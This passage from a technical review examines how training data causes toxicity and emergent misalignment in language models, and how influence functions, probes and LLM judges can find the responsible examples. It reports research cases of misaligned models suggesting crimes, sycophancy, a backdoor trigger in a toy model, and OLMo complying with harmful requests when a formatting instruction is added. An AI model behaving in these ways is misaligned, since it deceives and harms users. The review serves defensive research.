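Across the four models, IF-Guide lowered EMT by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 and TP by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. Adversarial suffixes drew toxic output from Pythia-410M on 22 of 100 prompts with IF-Guide, compared with 39 to 43 for the undefended and DPO versions.

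The loss of fluency is larger than the paper implies by calling it small. Perplexity rose by only 0.93 on the smallest model but by 5.18, or 29%, on Llama. Both 1B models ended up with higher perplexity than the undefended Pythia-410M. Coalson and colleagues blame the small training set and expect larger ones to help, but they didn't have the resources to test this.

The experiments also used Detoxify to select the target completions and score the results, so the measured gain may partly reflect how that classifier defines toxicity. With a different classifier, trained to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotyping, EMT on Pythia-1B fell from 0.548 to 0.245, a factor of 2.2 instead of 5.0. That was still better than Detoxify filtering (0.404) and RAD (0.286). Each result comes from a single training run.

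### Results for fine-tuning

In a separate experiment, Coalson and colleagues applied the penalty while fine-tuning already trained models on up to 800 million more tokens of OpenWebText. They also included the public versions of Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-12B, which EleutherAI had trained on a different collection, the Pile. EMT fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.7 and TP by a factor of 3.9 to 10.8, with the largest improvements on the two biggest models. About 400 million tokens were enough for a large reduction. Perplexity rose by at most 6.5% and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%, much smaller losses than in training from scratch.

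This is encouraging for developers who start from an existing model, but it differs from cleaning a harmful fine-tuning set. The models were already toxic, and the penalised tokens served as examples of what to unlearn. Deleting those tokens would not directly train the model against its existing toxicity. The experiment also lacks a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same text or on a filtered version of it.

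It is also unclear whether the method would work on unsafe chat replies. An insult usually depends on a few recognisable words, but instructions for fraud can consist entirely of ordinary words. Penalising a few of those words might leave the advice intact.

### Smaller scoring models and cost

Scoring a billion tokens with Llama 3.2 1B took 145 hours on one H100. Batching the gradients and using lower numerical precision made this about 2.5 times faster. Combining these changes with a smaller scoring model, Pythia-160M, cut the time to 7.5 hours.

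The smaller model's scores were good enough for the larger models. Coalson and colleagues tried every pairing of the four models trained from scratch. When a model used another model's scores instead of its own, EMT differed by at most 0.044 and accuracy by at most 1.7 points, but perplexity differed by up to 2.7. In the fine-tuning experiment, Pythia-1B selected the tokens for Pythia-12B.

On average, two scoring models agreed on 45% of the selected tokens. This is substantial agreement, since random selections of 2% would overlap by about 2%, but it also shows that quite different selections gave similar results. Any language model can probably recognise toxic words, which would make these scores easier to transfer between models than those for emergent misalignment in the experiments by Reddy and colleagues.

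Coalson and colleagues consider the method impractical for commercial pre-training on trillions of tokens, but a fine-tuning set is much smaller. Ten thousand chats of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total, would take about 45 minutes to score at the slowest of these rates.

### Whether the influence scores are needed

Coalson and colleagues measured the effects of selection and penalty separately on Pythia-410M. In the table, "plain influence" means token scores computed without subtracting non-toxic gradients or applying the three-step selection.

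| What the method selects | What happens to it | EMT | TP | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.571 | 0.575 | 20.80 | 47.6% |
| Documents, by Detoxify | Replaced | 0.356 | 0.334 | 20.60 | 46.4% |
| Documents, by Detoxify | Penalised | 0.272 | 0.211 | 88.43 | 16.9% |
| Tokens, by plain influence | Penalised | 0.445 | 0.434 | 21.04 | 48.1% |
| Tokens, by IF-Guide | Ignored (λ = 0) | 0.301 | 0.263 | 20.78 | 48.2% |
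| Tokens, by IF-Guide | Penalised (λ = 1) | 0.135 | 0.085 | 21.88 | 46.2% |

IF-Guide lowers expected maximum toxicity (EMT) by 0.221 more than Detoxify filtering does. Ignoring the selected tokens accounts for 0.055 of this difference, and penalizing them accounts for the other 0.166, or three quarters.

The classifier, Detoxify, did badly with the same penalty, but the comparison is unfair because Detoxify selected whole sequences. The penalty therefore fell mostly on ordinary prose and ruined the model. This shows that a penalty needs precise selection, but a classifier that labels single words or sentences might provide that too, and the paper doesn't test one.

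Wang and colleagues continued pre-training OLMo 1B on data that included toxic Reddit posts, using a simple classifier to label toxic sentences. Their gentler penalty on these sentences kept the model's output far less toxic than ordinary training on the same posts. Perplexity on general text did not change, and on harmless Reddit text it was 17.91, compared with 17.41 after ordinary training. They penalised only the sentences that the classifier labelled toxic with the most confidence, because penalising harmless text did more damage than missing toxic text.

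In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a small classifier to label medical tokens and kept new models from learning them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this harmed knowledge of biology less than deleting whole documents did. Rathi and Radford mention influence scores only as a possible next step. Neither study compares its classifier with IF-Guide, so influence scores may still find tokens that a classifier would miss.

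### Suppression or deletion

Suppression keeps the harmless part of each document and still exposes the model to toxic text, which may help it recognise toxicity. Wang and colleagues found that probes distinguished toxic comments better in their models, whether the toxic sentences were penalised or merely ignored, than in a model that had not seen the toxic posts. Coalson and colleagues asked two chat-tuned versions of Pythia-2.8B to label 200 sentences. The IF-Guide version recognised 76.7% of the toxic ones, compared with 87.5% for the ordinary version. But both models also labelled most harmless sentences toxic, so the test is weak evidence of how well either understands toxicity.

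To use token scores, a developer has to store them, change the training loss and tune several settings that are easy to get wrong, whereas deleting documents requires only a cutoff. On Pythia-410M, TP was 0.43 with no neighbours on each side of a marked token, 0.09 with one and 0.45 with two. Raising the share of selected tokens from 2% to 2.5% increased perplexity from 21.9 to 26.3.

Keeping harmful text in the input can also make a safeguard easier to undo. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text to restore the ability they had removed. Models trained with the medical tokens replaced by a blank marker needed about four times as many tokens to recover as models trained with those tokens only ignored in the loss. IF-Guide's own models may have a similar weakness. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in Pythia-1B's activations that separates toxic from non-toxic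 prompts, and pushing the IF-Guide model backwards along it raised both toxicity measures to 1.0. Such a strong push can also produce nonsense that a classifier misreads, but the result suggests that the model had learned to produce toxic text and to hold it back.

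## Narrow bad examples that make a model broadly misaligned

Toxic completions resemble the toxic training text that causes them, and unsafe replies resemble the unsafe replies in the training data. In emergent misalignment, the bad behaviour doesn't resemble the examples that cause it. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. A filter that looks for similar training examples can easily miss the cause. Influence functions estimate how an example affects the model, so they should have a clear advantage over simpler filters here.

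Experiments only partly support using influence functions to find these examples. Influence scores can show which of many bad examples do the most damage. But in a test with risky financial advice, deleting the examples an influence function picked reduced misalignment barely more than deleting examples at random, while filtering with an LLM judge removed it completely. With insecure code, gradients were of little use for finding the bad examples until the model had been fine-tuned on that code.

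### How a narrow lesson spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The misalignment didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code when the request framed it as educational. Because the request changes the effect, a filter can't judge such an example by the code alone.

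In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers, which are probably harder for a filter to detect, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

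Wang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed the misalignment. The likely explanation is that the model learned to imitate malicious characters in pre-training, and that training on bad advice makes it act like one. If so, a direction in the activations connects the car advice to the bank robbery, and a filter could target that direction.

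### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Kowal and colleagues developed Concept Influence, a method meant to keep a target answer's incidental content from affecting the scores. When they asked one misaligned model about revenge, it recommended buying a weapon, but it also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. They grouped the training data by topic to see what had influenced this answer. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence gave them to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

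To define a concept, choose one layer of the model and write a(x) for its activations on a text x. The concept is a direction v in these activations, such as one that marks "evil" answers. Its strength on x is

f(x) = vᵀ a(x)

Concept Influence uses this number in place of the loss on a target answer. Extra weight on training example k moves the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹ ∇L(k), so the effect on the concept is

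**concept score of example k = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(k)**

A high score means that training on example k strengthens the concept on the test text x, so a developer should delete the examples with the highest scores. (The published formula leaves out the minus sign, and this omission would reverse the ranking.) For x, Kowal and colleagues took the five answers from the fine-tuned model that an LLM judge had rated worst and averaged their gradients. Using only the worst answer made little difference.

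The method still needs the Hessian and a gradient for every training example, so it takes as long as an ordinary influence function. Simplifying the formula leads to two much cheaper scores. By the chain rule, the training gradient splits into two parts:

∇L(k) = J(k)ᵀ g(k)

Here g(k) describes how the loss depends on the layer's activations, and J(k) describes how those activations depend on the parameters. Similarly, ∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀ v. Both equations cover only the parameters up to the chosen layer, since later parameters don't affect the concept's strength at that layer.

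| Simplification | What remains of the score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Replace H with the identity matrix | −vᵀ J(x) J(k)ᵀ g(k) | The loss curves equally in every direction |
| Replace J(x) J(k)ᵀ with the identity matrix | −vᵀ g(k) | A push on the activations for the training text carries over unchanged to the test text |
| Replace −g(k) with a difference in activations | vᵀ [a(k) − a(k′)], called projection difference | Training pushes the activations from those of the model's own answer, k′, towards those of the training answer, k |
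| Drop the model's own answer | vᵀ a(k), called the vector filter | The concept is equally strong in all of the model's own answers |

Replacing J(x) J(k)ᵀ is the most questionable step for emergent misalignment, because it removes the test text from the score. Under the full formula, training on a wrong arithmetic answer could strengthen "evil" on a question about revenge, even if nothing in the arithmetic looks evil. Without the J matrices, an example can score highly only if it pushes the concept on its own text. Replacing −g(k) with the difference between two answers' activations is a rule of thumb. That difference may point roughly where training would push the activations, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

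The last two scores can rank the same examples differently. In this invented case, the concept is "evil" and the numbers are its strength in each answer.

| Training example | Training answer | Model's own answer | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless answer about revenge | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Dangerous advice about headaches | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| A wrong sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

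The vector filter ranks the answer about revenge first, although the model would have given a similar answer without any training. Projection difference correctly ranks the medical advice first, but it requires generating an answer to every training prompt, so it took about two and a half times as long as the vector filter. Both scores miss the wrong sum.

### Four half-bad datasets

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each made up of half good and half bad examples. The bad halves contained extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty answers to school maths problems. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the faulty answer doubles 48 instead of halving it. The good and bad halves covered the same subjects, so a filter could not separate them by topic.

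They scored every example with four methods (ordinary influence functions with EK-FAC, Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter), removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, and retrained. An LLM judge then rated the new models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

For the "evil" trait on Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The scores that need less compute often matched or beat ordinary influence functions when the training data covered subjects similar to the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the faulty maths answers, projection difference became less reliable and the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. This fits the derivation, since the text of a wrong maths answer doesn't look evil by itself.

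For sycophancy on Qwen, Concept Influence and projection difference both beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset, and projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5, so subtracting what the model would have said anyway probably helped. For both traits on Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a concept direction. But insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned at all, so there was little to filter in that case.

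The advantage of Concept Influence seems to come mostly from the direction it targets. The two lower-compute methods use the same direction but no parameter gradients, and their scores generally correlated more closely with those of Concept Influence than with those of ordinary influence functions. Because the direction comes from outside the dataset, a developer has to know which trait to look for. Kowal and colleagues avoided this requirement in a toy model with 33 million parameters and a hidden trigger. They compared the model's internal features before and after training in the trigger, and used the new features as concepts. This found the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of 0.946, where random ranking would score 0.5.

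Training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20% of a mixture could produce a much more misaligned model than training on all of it. With insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report an "evil" score of about 1 for the model trained on the full mixture and about 10 for the model trained on the top-ranked examples. They conclude that a small share of the data can cause most of the misalignment.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Half of the full mixture is good data, which can itself suppress emergent misalignment, and a good ranking leaves most of that half out. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on narrow bad advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat, and only one of them became clearly misaligned. Showing that the selected examples are unusually harmful would require comparing them with other bad examples.

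### Some bad examples do more damage than others

Paulo and colleagues made that comparison by training OLMo 3 7B on datasets that contained only bad advice. Training on the full set of bad career advice gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference.

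The differences were larger when they trained on a small part of the data. One selection of 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another gave 20%. They also split the examples into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the top group raised the misalignment rate by 20 percentage points and the bottom group lowered it by 20. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order, so the scores were informative across the whole ranking.

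Some bad examples are therefore much more harmful than others, and influence scores can partly identify them. But removing only the worst examples doesn't make the model safe. Training on just the 20% of examples with the lowest scores still produced a misaligned model, and training on a random 5% of the data led to slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. When a dataset is entirely bad, a developer would do better to discard all of it than to filter it by influence score.

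The Hessian made little difference here. The cosine similarity between gradients at the end of training separated the examples almost as well as EK-FAC did on all three advice datasets. An example's length and the model's loss on it had little or no predictive value.

It is less clear what makes an example influential. One top-ranked answer told a digital marketer to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. Another suggested explaining a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. An answer near the bottom recommended a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but barely harmful. An LLM judge graded the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety and other qualities. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with the influence scores, but selecting data by these grades changed the misalignment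 rate less than selecting by influence.

This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtle errors do slightly more harm. Some of the difference may come from how they measured misalignment. They counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of these answers.

The ranking also depends on the model. When Paulo and colleagues scored the same data with two training runs of one model, the rankings had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and for some pairs it was negative on career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores still helped, but usually less than using OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family didn't clearly agree more than models from different families.

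### Risky financial advice

Rosser and Lee tested filters on 12,000 examples, half of them risky financial advice and half ordinary chats. Each filter removed half of the examples, so a perfect filter could remove all the risky advice and none of the ordinary chats.

| Filter | Misaligned answers | Financial examples removed | Ordinary chats removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.72% | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 13.94% | 3,019 | 2,981 |
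| EK-FAC | 12.15% | 4,249 | 1,751 |
| Activations | 6.14% | 4,058 | 1,942 |
| Probe | 2.65% | 4,583 | 1,417 |
| LLM judge | 0.00% | 5,837 | 163 |
| Perfect filter | 0.00% | 6,000 | 0 |

The activation method is related to projection difference, but it compares two models on one text rather than two answers in one model. Rosser and Lee measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on questions that reveal the misalignment, then ranked the training examples by how far their activations had shifted in the same direction. For the probe, a language model wrote the texts with and without the trait.

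The activation method left slightly more bad examples in the data than EK-FAC did, yet the model trained on its filtered data gave half as many misaligned answers. Some bad examples cause more misalignment than others, and the activation method may have removed more of the worst ones. Each filter deleted nearly 2,000 ordinary chats, and EK-FAC may have deleted more of those that limited the misalignment, which could also explain the difference.

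The gap of six percentage points is too large to come from the choice of sampled answers alone. But Rosser and Lee report only one result per filter, so some of the gap could be variation between training runs. Such variation could also account for some of the drop from 18.72% to 13.94% after random removal, which left the balance of good and bad data almost unchanged.

The share of bad examples a filter finds is still a useful guide to how much it reduces misalignment when the differences between filters are large. The judge found 97.3% of the bad examples, and filtering with it removed the misalignment entirely. The probe came second on both measures. Detection is an unreliable guide when two filters find similar numbers of bad examples, or when all of the data is bad.

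The judge's task was also easy. Almost all of the bad examples were about money and came from a different source than the ordinary chats, so a filter that only detected financial advice could have done nearly as well. Mixing risky and sound financial advice would have tested more fairly whether the judge can detect harm. WildGuard's near-perfect detection in the mixed-advice test by Paulo and colleagues suggests that a content-based filter could pass such a test.

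EK-FAC's weak result is harder to explain, because Paulo and colleagues found that it filtered their mixture at least as well as WildGuard did. The difference may come from the target, since Paulo and colleagues contrasted better and worse answers and Rosser and Lee don't mention doing so.

### Documents that match the concept but do no harm

Activation-based filters rely on the assumption that an example which strongly activates a harmful concept will also teach it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption on web documents in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first looked for features that cause misalignment in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Strengthening a Gemma 3 27B feature that is normally active on attempts to turn an assistant "evil" made 62% of the model's answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad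 advice had made at most 35% of answers misaligned. This supports using a concept direction as a target, although several quite different features had similar effects.

They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated these features, much as the vector filter would. The top documents described villains, domination and abuse, or were written in a mocking tone. If activation reliably predicted how a document affects a model, training on these documents should make the model misaligned.

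Fine-tuning on the documents themselves caused little misalignment. Vetter and colleagues paired 1,000 of them with suitable prompts, cleaned up their formatting and fine-tuned Gemma 3 on the result. At most 4.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. A language model then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, and training on these raised the misalignment rate to 10.4%, with 9.6% incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents gave only 4.0%, so the content of the documents contributed to the misalignment.

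A document can thus match a harmful concept closely and still do little harm, depending on its form. On a mixture of web text and chats, the vector filter might delete many stories about villains and leave the damaging chats in place. The evidence is not conclusive, because incoherent answers could not count as misaligned, which may have hidden some of the effect. It is also unclear whether the important difference was the question-and-answer format or that a model wrote the text.

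### Insecure code before and after fine-tuning

The advice experiments don't show whether gradients can connect texts as different as insecure code and malicious answers about everyday life. Reddy and colleagues tested this by ranking examples of insecure and secure code according to how similar their gradients were to those of a misaligned model's own answers.

The last column of the table uses each AUC to estimate what share of the deleted code would be insecure if a developer removed the top half of the ranking. The estimate assumes that the scores of secure and insecure code follow bell curves of equal width.

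| Model that computes the gradients | AUC | Insecure share of the deleted half |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after fine-tuning on insecure code | 0.865 | 78% |
| Qwen, after fine-tuning on insecure code | 0.604 | 57% |
| Qwen, before that fine-tuning | 0.552 | 54% |
| Mistral, before that fine-tuning | 0.431 | 45% |

Random deletion would give 50%. Only the fine-tuned Mistral model does much better, and a filter based on the original Mistral model would do slightly worse than chance. A developer cleaning the data before any fine-tuning would have only the original model. They would also lack the misaligned answers, which in this experiment came from models that had already become misaligned.

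Even the AUC of 0.865 has more than one possible explanation. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, so their gradients could differ between the two sets partly for that reason, whether or not the insecure examples had any link to the harmful answers. Ranking the code against harmless answers from the same models would test this. If the AUC stayed high, the scores would be measuring familiarity rather than harm. Reddy and colleagues don't report such a test.

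A developer can still fine-tune first and trace the cause afterwards, but this requires an extra training run and produces a misaligned model. The developer may also be able to repair that model without finding the bad examples. When Wang and colleagues continued fine-tuning their insecure-code model on harmless data, 200 examples were enough to suppress the misalignment fully.

### Predicting misalignment from the data alone

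A filter that works before fine-tuning has to predict how the data will affect the model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this by reading the dataset. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Leading language models were poor at predicting which kinds would increase, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

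A more structured forecaster, which uses no gradients or activations, reached 0.801. A language model searches the dataset for harmful patterns and writes a report, which is then used to score how strongly and how broadly the data pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how often each kind of misbehaviour usually emerges and how prone the target model already is to it.

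Chen and colleagues also gave the forecasts to an LLM classifier that decided which examples to delete. The forecasts made the classifier more accurate on a labelled mixture of good and bad examples, especially for coding answers that were deliberately poor. They then filtered 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed content moderation. Training on the filtered data produced the smallest increase in misalignment on the multiple-choice questions for all four models, with one tie. But the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of conversations at random.

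The benefit of filtering was also unclear in simulated conversations, where an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour from GPT-4.1. The misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all of it, but the error bars overlapped. This is possibly because the forecaster learned to evaluate whole datasets, while filtering requires evaluating single examples. Chen and colleagues suggest using influence scores to evaluate single examples, but they haven't tested this.

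## Wrongly labelled preference pairs

Some training data is harmful only because it is labelled wrongly. For example, a preference pair may contain an insult and a polite refusal, and what the model learns depends on which answer is labelled as better. Influence scores can help find wrong labels, which a developer may then be able to correct instead of deleting the example.

The largest test of this used OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Xiao and Aranguri reduced a harmful behaviour by 63% by deleting suspect pairs and by 78% by swapping their labels. But swapping the labels of the same number of random pairs also reduced it by 35%, and swapping labels made the model somewhat worse at maths.

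### An example's influence on itself

The search for wrong labels is one of the oldest uses of influence functions in machine learning. Its simplest form needs no target set, because each training example serves as its own target. The result is the example's self-influence:

**self-influence of example k = (1/N) ∇L(k)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(k)**

Self-influence estimates how much the loss on a training example would rise if the developer removed it and retrained. A correctly labelled photo of a cat has many similar photos to support its label, so the model would still recognise it. If the same photo is labelled "truck", the model probably learned that label from this photo alone, and the loss would rise sharply. When a mean is fitted to the points 1, 2, 3 and 10, the 10 has a self-influence of 9, while the other three have 2.25, 1 and 0.25.

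Koh and Liang flipped the spam or not-spam labels on 10% of 4,147 training emails. They then simulated a person who checks the emails in order of self-influence and corrects the errors. This repaired the dataset faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first or in random order.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* and ran a similar test on 50,000 small photographs. They gave 10% of the photos the wrong label that a trained model rated most likely. The top 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while influence functions restricted to the network's last layer found less than half. Only about four in ten of the photos in TracIn's top 20% had a wrong label, so a person would still need to check them.

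Self-influence works for isolated mistakes. When many examples share the same mistake, they pull the model towards it, so each one can have lower self-influence than a correct example. For example, if the data is 1, 2, 3, 10, 10, 10 and the three 10s are errors, the mean is 6, and the 1 has the highest self-influence (4.2), compared with 2.7 for each 10. To find systematic errors, a developer needs a target outside the training data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) used test images that the model had misclassified. At one cutoff, this flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones.

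### Training on pairs of answers

Developers often finish training a language model on preference pairs, in which a person or another model has marked one of two answers as better. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They then train the language model to write answers with high scores. The reward model's loss on a pair is

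**loss = −log σ(m), with m = r(accepted answer) − r(rejected answer)**

Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) converts the margin m into the probability that the accepted answer is better. If m = 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If someone swaps the labels, m becomes −2 and the loss rises to 2.13.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps this loss but needs no separate reward model. It computes r from the language model itself:

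r(answer) = β log (probability of the answer now / its probability before DPO)

The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. DPO makes accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. A wrong label doesn't change the text of either answer, but it makes DPO favour the worse one. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang et al., 2026) shows that, in a simplified model, a flipped label changes only the sign of the difference between the two answers' features.

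### A fault that nobody planted

AllenAI trained OLMo 2 7B with ordinary fine-tuning and then with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs, which it built automatically. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest.

After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. For example, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Before DPO, the model refused both versions every time.

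That example is extreme. Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 answers to each of 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with such a formatting instruction. An LLM judge rated 7.63% of the answers harmful. The rate was near zero before DPO, and it stayed low after DPO when the formatting instruction was missing. The larger OLMo 2 32B had the same fault, with a rate of about 25%.

The pairs that seem to cause this contain a harmful or crude request, often with detailed instructions about tone and format. In one, the user asks for a poem that mocks a public figure's looks. The accepted answer is the poem, and the rejected answer is a refusal. GPT-4o may have graded the poem higher because it followed the instructions, although Xiao and Aranguri didn't test why the grading went wrong.

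### Scoring a pair by its two answers

Xiao and Aranguri's probe compares the difference between the two answers in a pair with the difference between a harmful and a harmless answer:

1. Find prompts that trigger the fault. They used 150 generated prompts that got a harmful answer only from the model after DPO, and only with the formatting instruction attached.
2. For each prompt, run the harmful answer and a harmless one through the model from before DPO. Average the activations at layer 20 over each answer's tokens, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.
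3. Average the 150 differences. The result is the probe.
4. For each training pair, subtract the rejected answer's average activations from the accepted answer's in the same way.
5. Score the pair by the cosine similarity between its difference and the probe.

The subtraction removes much of what the two answers have in common, such as their topic. Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the probe is (1, 0). A compliant answer has activations (3, 5), and a refusal has (1, 5). If the data marks the compliant answer as better, the difference is (2, 0) and the score is 1. If the labels are swapped, the score is −1. A filter that used only the prompt would give both versions the same score.

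LESS, the gradient method in the comparison, also uses both answers, since the DPO loss depends on both. But it compares gradients instead of activations, which is closer to what an influence function measures. The probe relies on the assumption that the behaviour corresponds to a direction in the activations. There is good evidence for this here, because adding the probe to the earlier model's activations raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% when the formatting instruction was present, and hardly changed it otherwise.

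The third method used an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, to rate the toxicity of both answers in a pair. The pair's score was the accepted answer's rating minus the rejected answer's.

### Deleting pairs and swapping labels

For each method, Xiao and Aranguri changed the 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on the 120 test prompts. Training on the unchanged data gave 7.63%.

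| Ranking | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

All three methods found pairs that affect the harmful rate. With 30,000 deletions, the probe reduced the rate by 63%, the judge by 53% and LESS by 24%, compared with 13% for random deletion. With 30,000 swaps, the reductions were 78% for the probe, 67% for LESS and 51% for the judge.

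The probe's lead is less certain than it appears from these figures, because the probe and LESS each beat the other in three of the six columns. With the judge, deleting only 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, reduced the rate by 54%. A developer who wants to delete as little as possible would do better with the judge, although ranking the pairs with it takes more compute than with a trained probe.

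Some of the differences probably come from chance variation between training runs, which the published error margins don't include. Deleting random pairs should have almost no effect, but the results range from 6.67% to 8.18%. The result for LESS also rose from 3.10% after 12,000 deletions to 5.78% after 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy further down the ranking. This could explain why more deletions stopped helping, but not why they undid most of the gain. If the extra 18,000 pairs had been teaching the model to refuse, swapping them should have done more damage, yet swapping all 30,000 gave one of the best results in the table.

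The capability results show how much swapping hurt performance. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and the last column gives the share of safe requests in XSTest that the model refused.

| Training | Harmful answers | GSM8K | IFEval | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | near 0% | 53.8% | 65.2% | 14.4% |
| DPO on all pairs | 7.63% | 72.5% | 70.9% | 6.8% |
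| 30,000 random pairs deleted | 6.67% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 8.8% |
| 30,000 pairs deleted by probe | 2.86% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| 30,000 random pairs swapped | 4.96% | 68.5% | 73.5% | 10.8% |
| 30,000 pairs swapped by probe | 1.66% | 68.2% | 73.7% | 11.2% |

Deletion left maths and instruction following intact. Swapping lowered the maths score by about four points, whether the pairs were chosen by the probe or at random. Random swapping seems to undo part of DPO. It makes 8% of the pairs conflict with the rest, and on every measure except IFEval it moves the model's score back towards its value before DPO.

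This matters for the 78% figure. When Xiao and Aranguri deleted the pairs the probe picked out, the harmful rate was 3.8 points lower than when they deleted random pairs, and the equivalent difference for swapping was 3.3 points. Swapping may therefore work better than deletion mostly because it weakens DPO in general, not because it corrects the faulty labels.

They also tried filtering by source model. For each ranking, they identified the four models whose accepted answers were most over-represented among the 3,000 pairs ranked worst, then deleted every pair with an answer from any of them. The best version, which compared each pair with the 150 differences separately instead of with their average, lowered the harmful rate to 1.17% with no loss in maths. But those four models wrote the accepted answer in about a quarter of all pairs, so this removed far more data than the other tests.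 The rankings picked different sets of models, and removing any of the sets lowered the rate to 3.3% or less. Without a test that removes four random models, it is hard to know how much the choice of models mattered.

### Why a swap can do more than a deletion

The loss formula gives a reason to expect swapping to work better when the label really is wrong. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. Training on the pair pushes the model towards that label with a strength of 1 − p. Deleting the pair removes this push. Swapping removes it too, and adds a push of strength p in the opposite direction, so the total change is 1. To first order,

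**effect of swapping = effect of deleting ÷ (1 − p)**

Swapping the labels has twice the effect of deleting the pair when the model gives the wrong label a probability of p = 0.5, and ten times the effect when p = 0.9. The advantage is greatest when the model has learned the wrong label well, because the pair then contributes little to the gradient and deleting it changes little.

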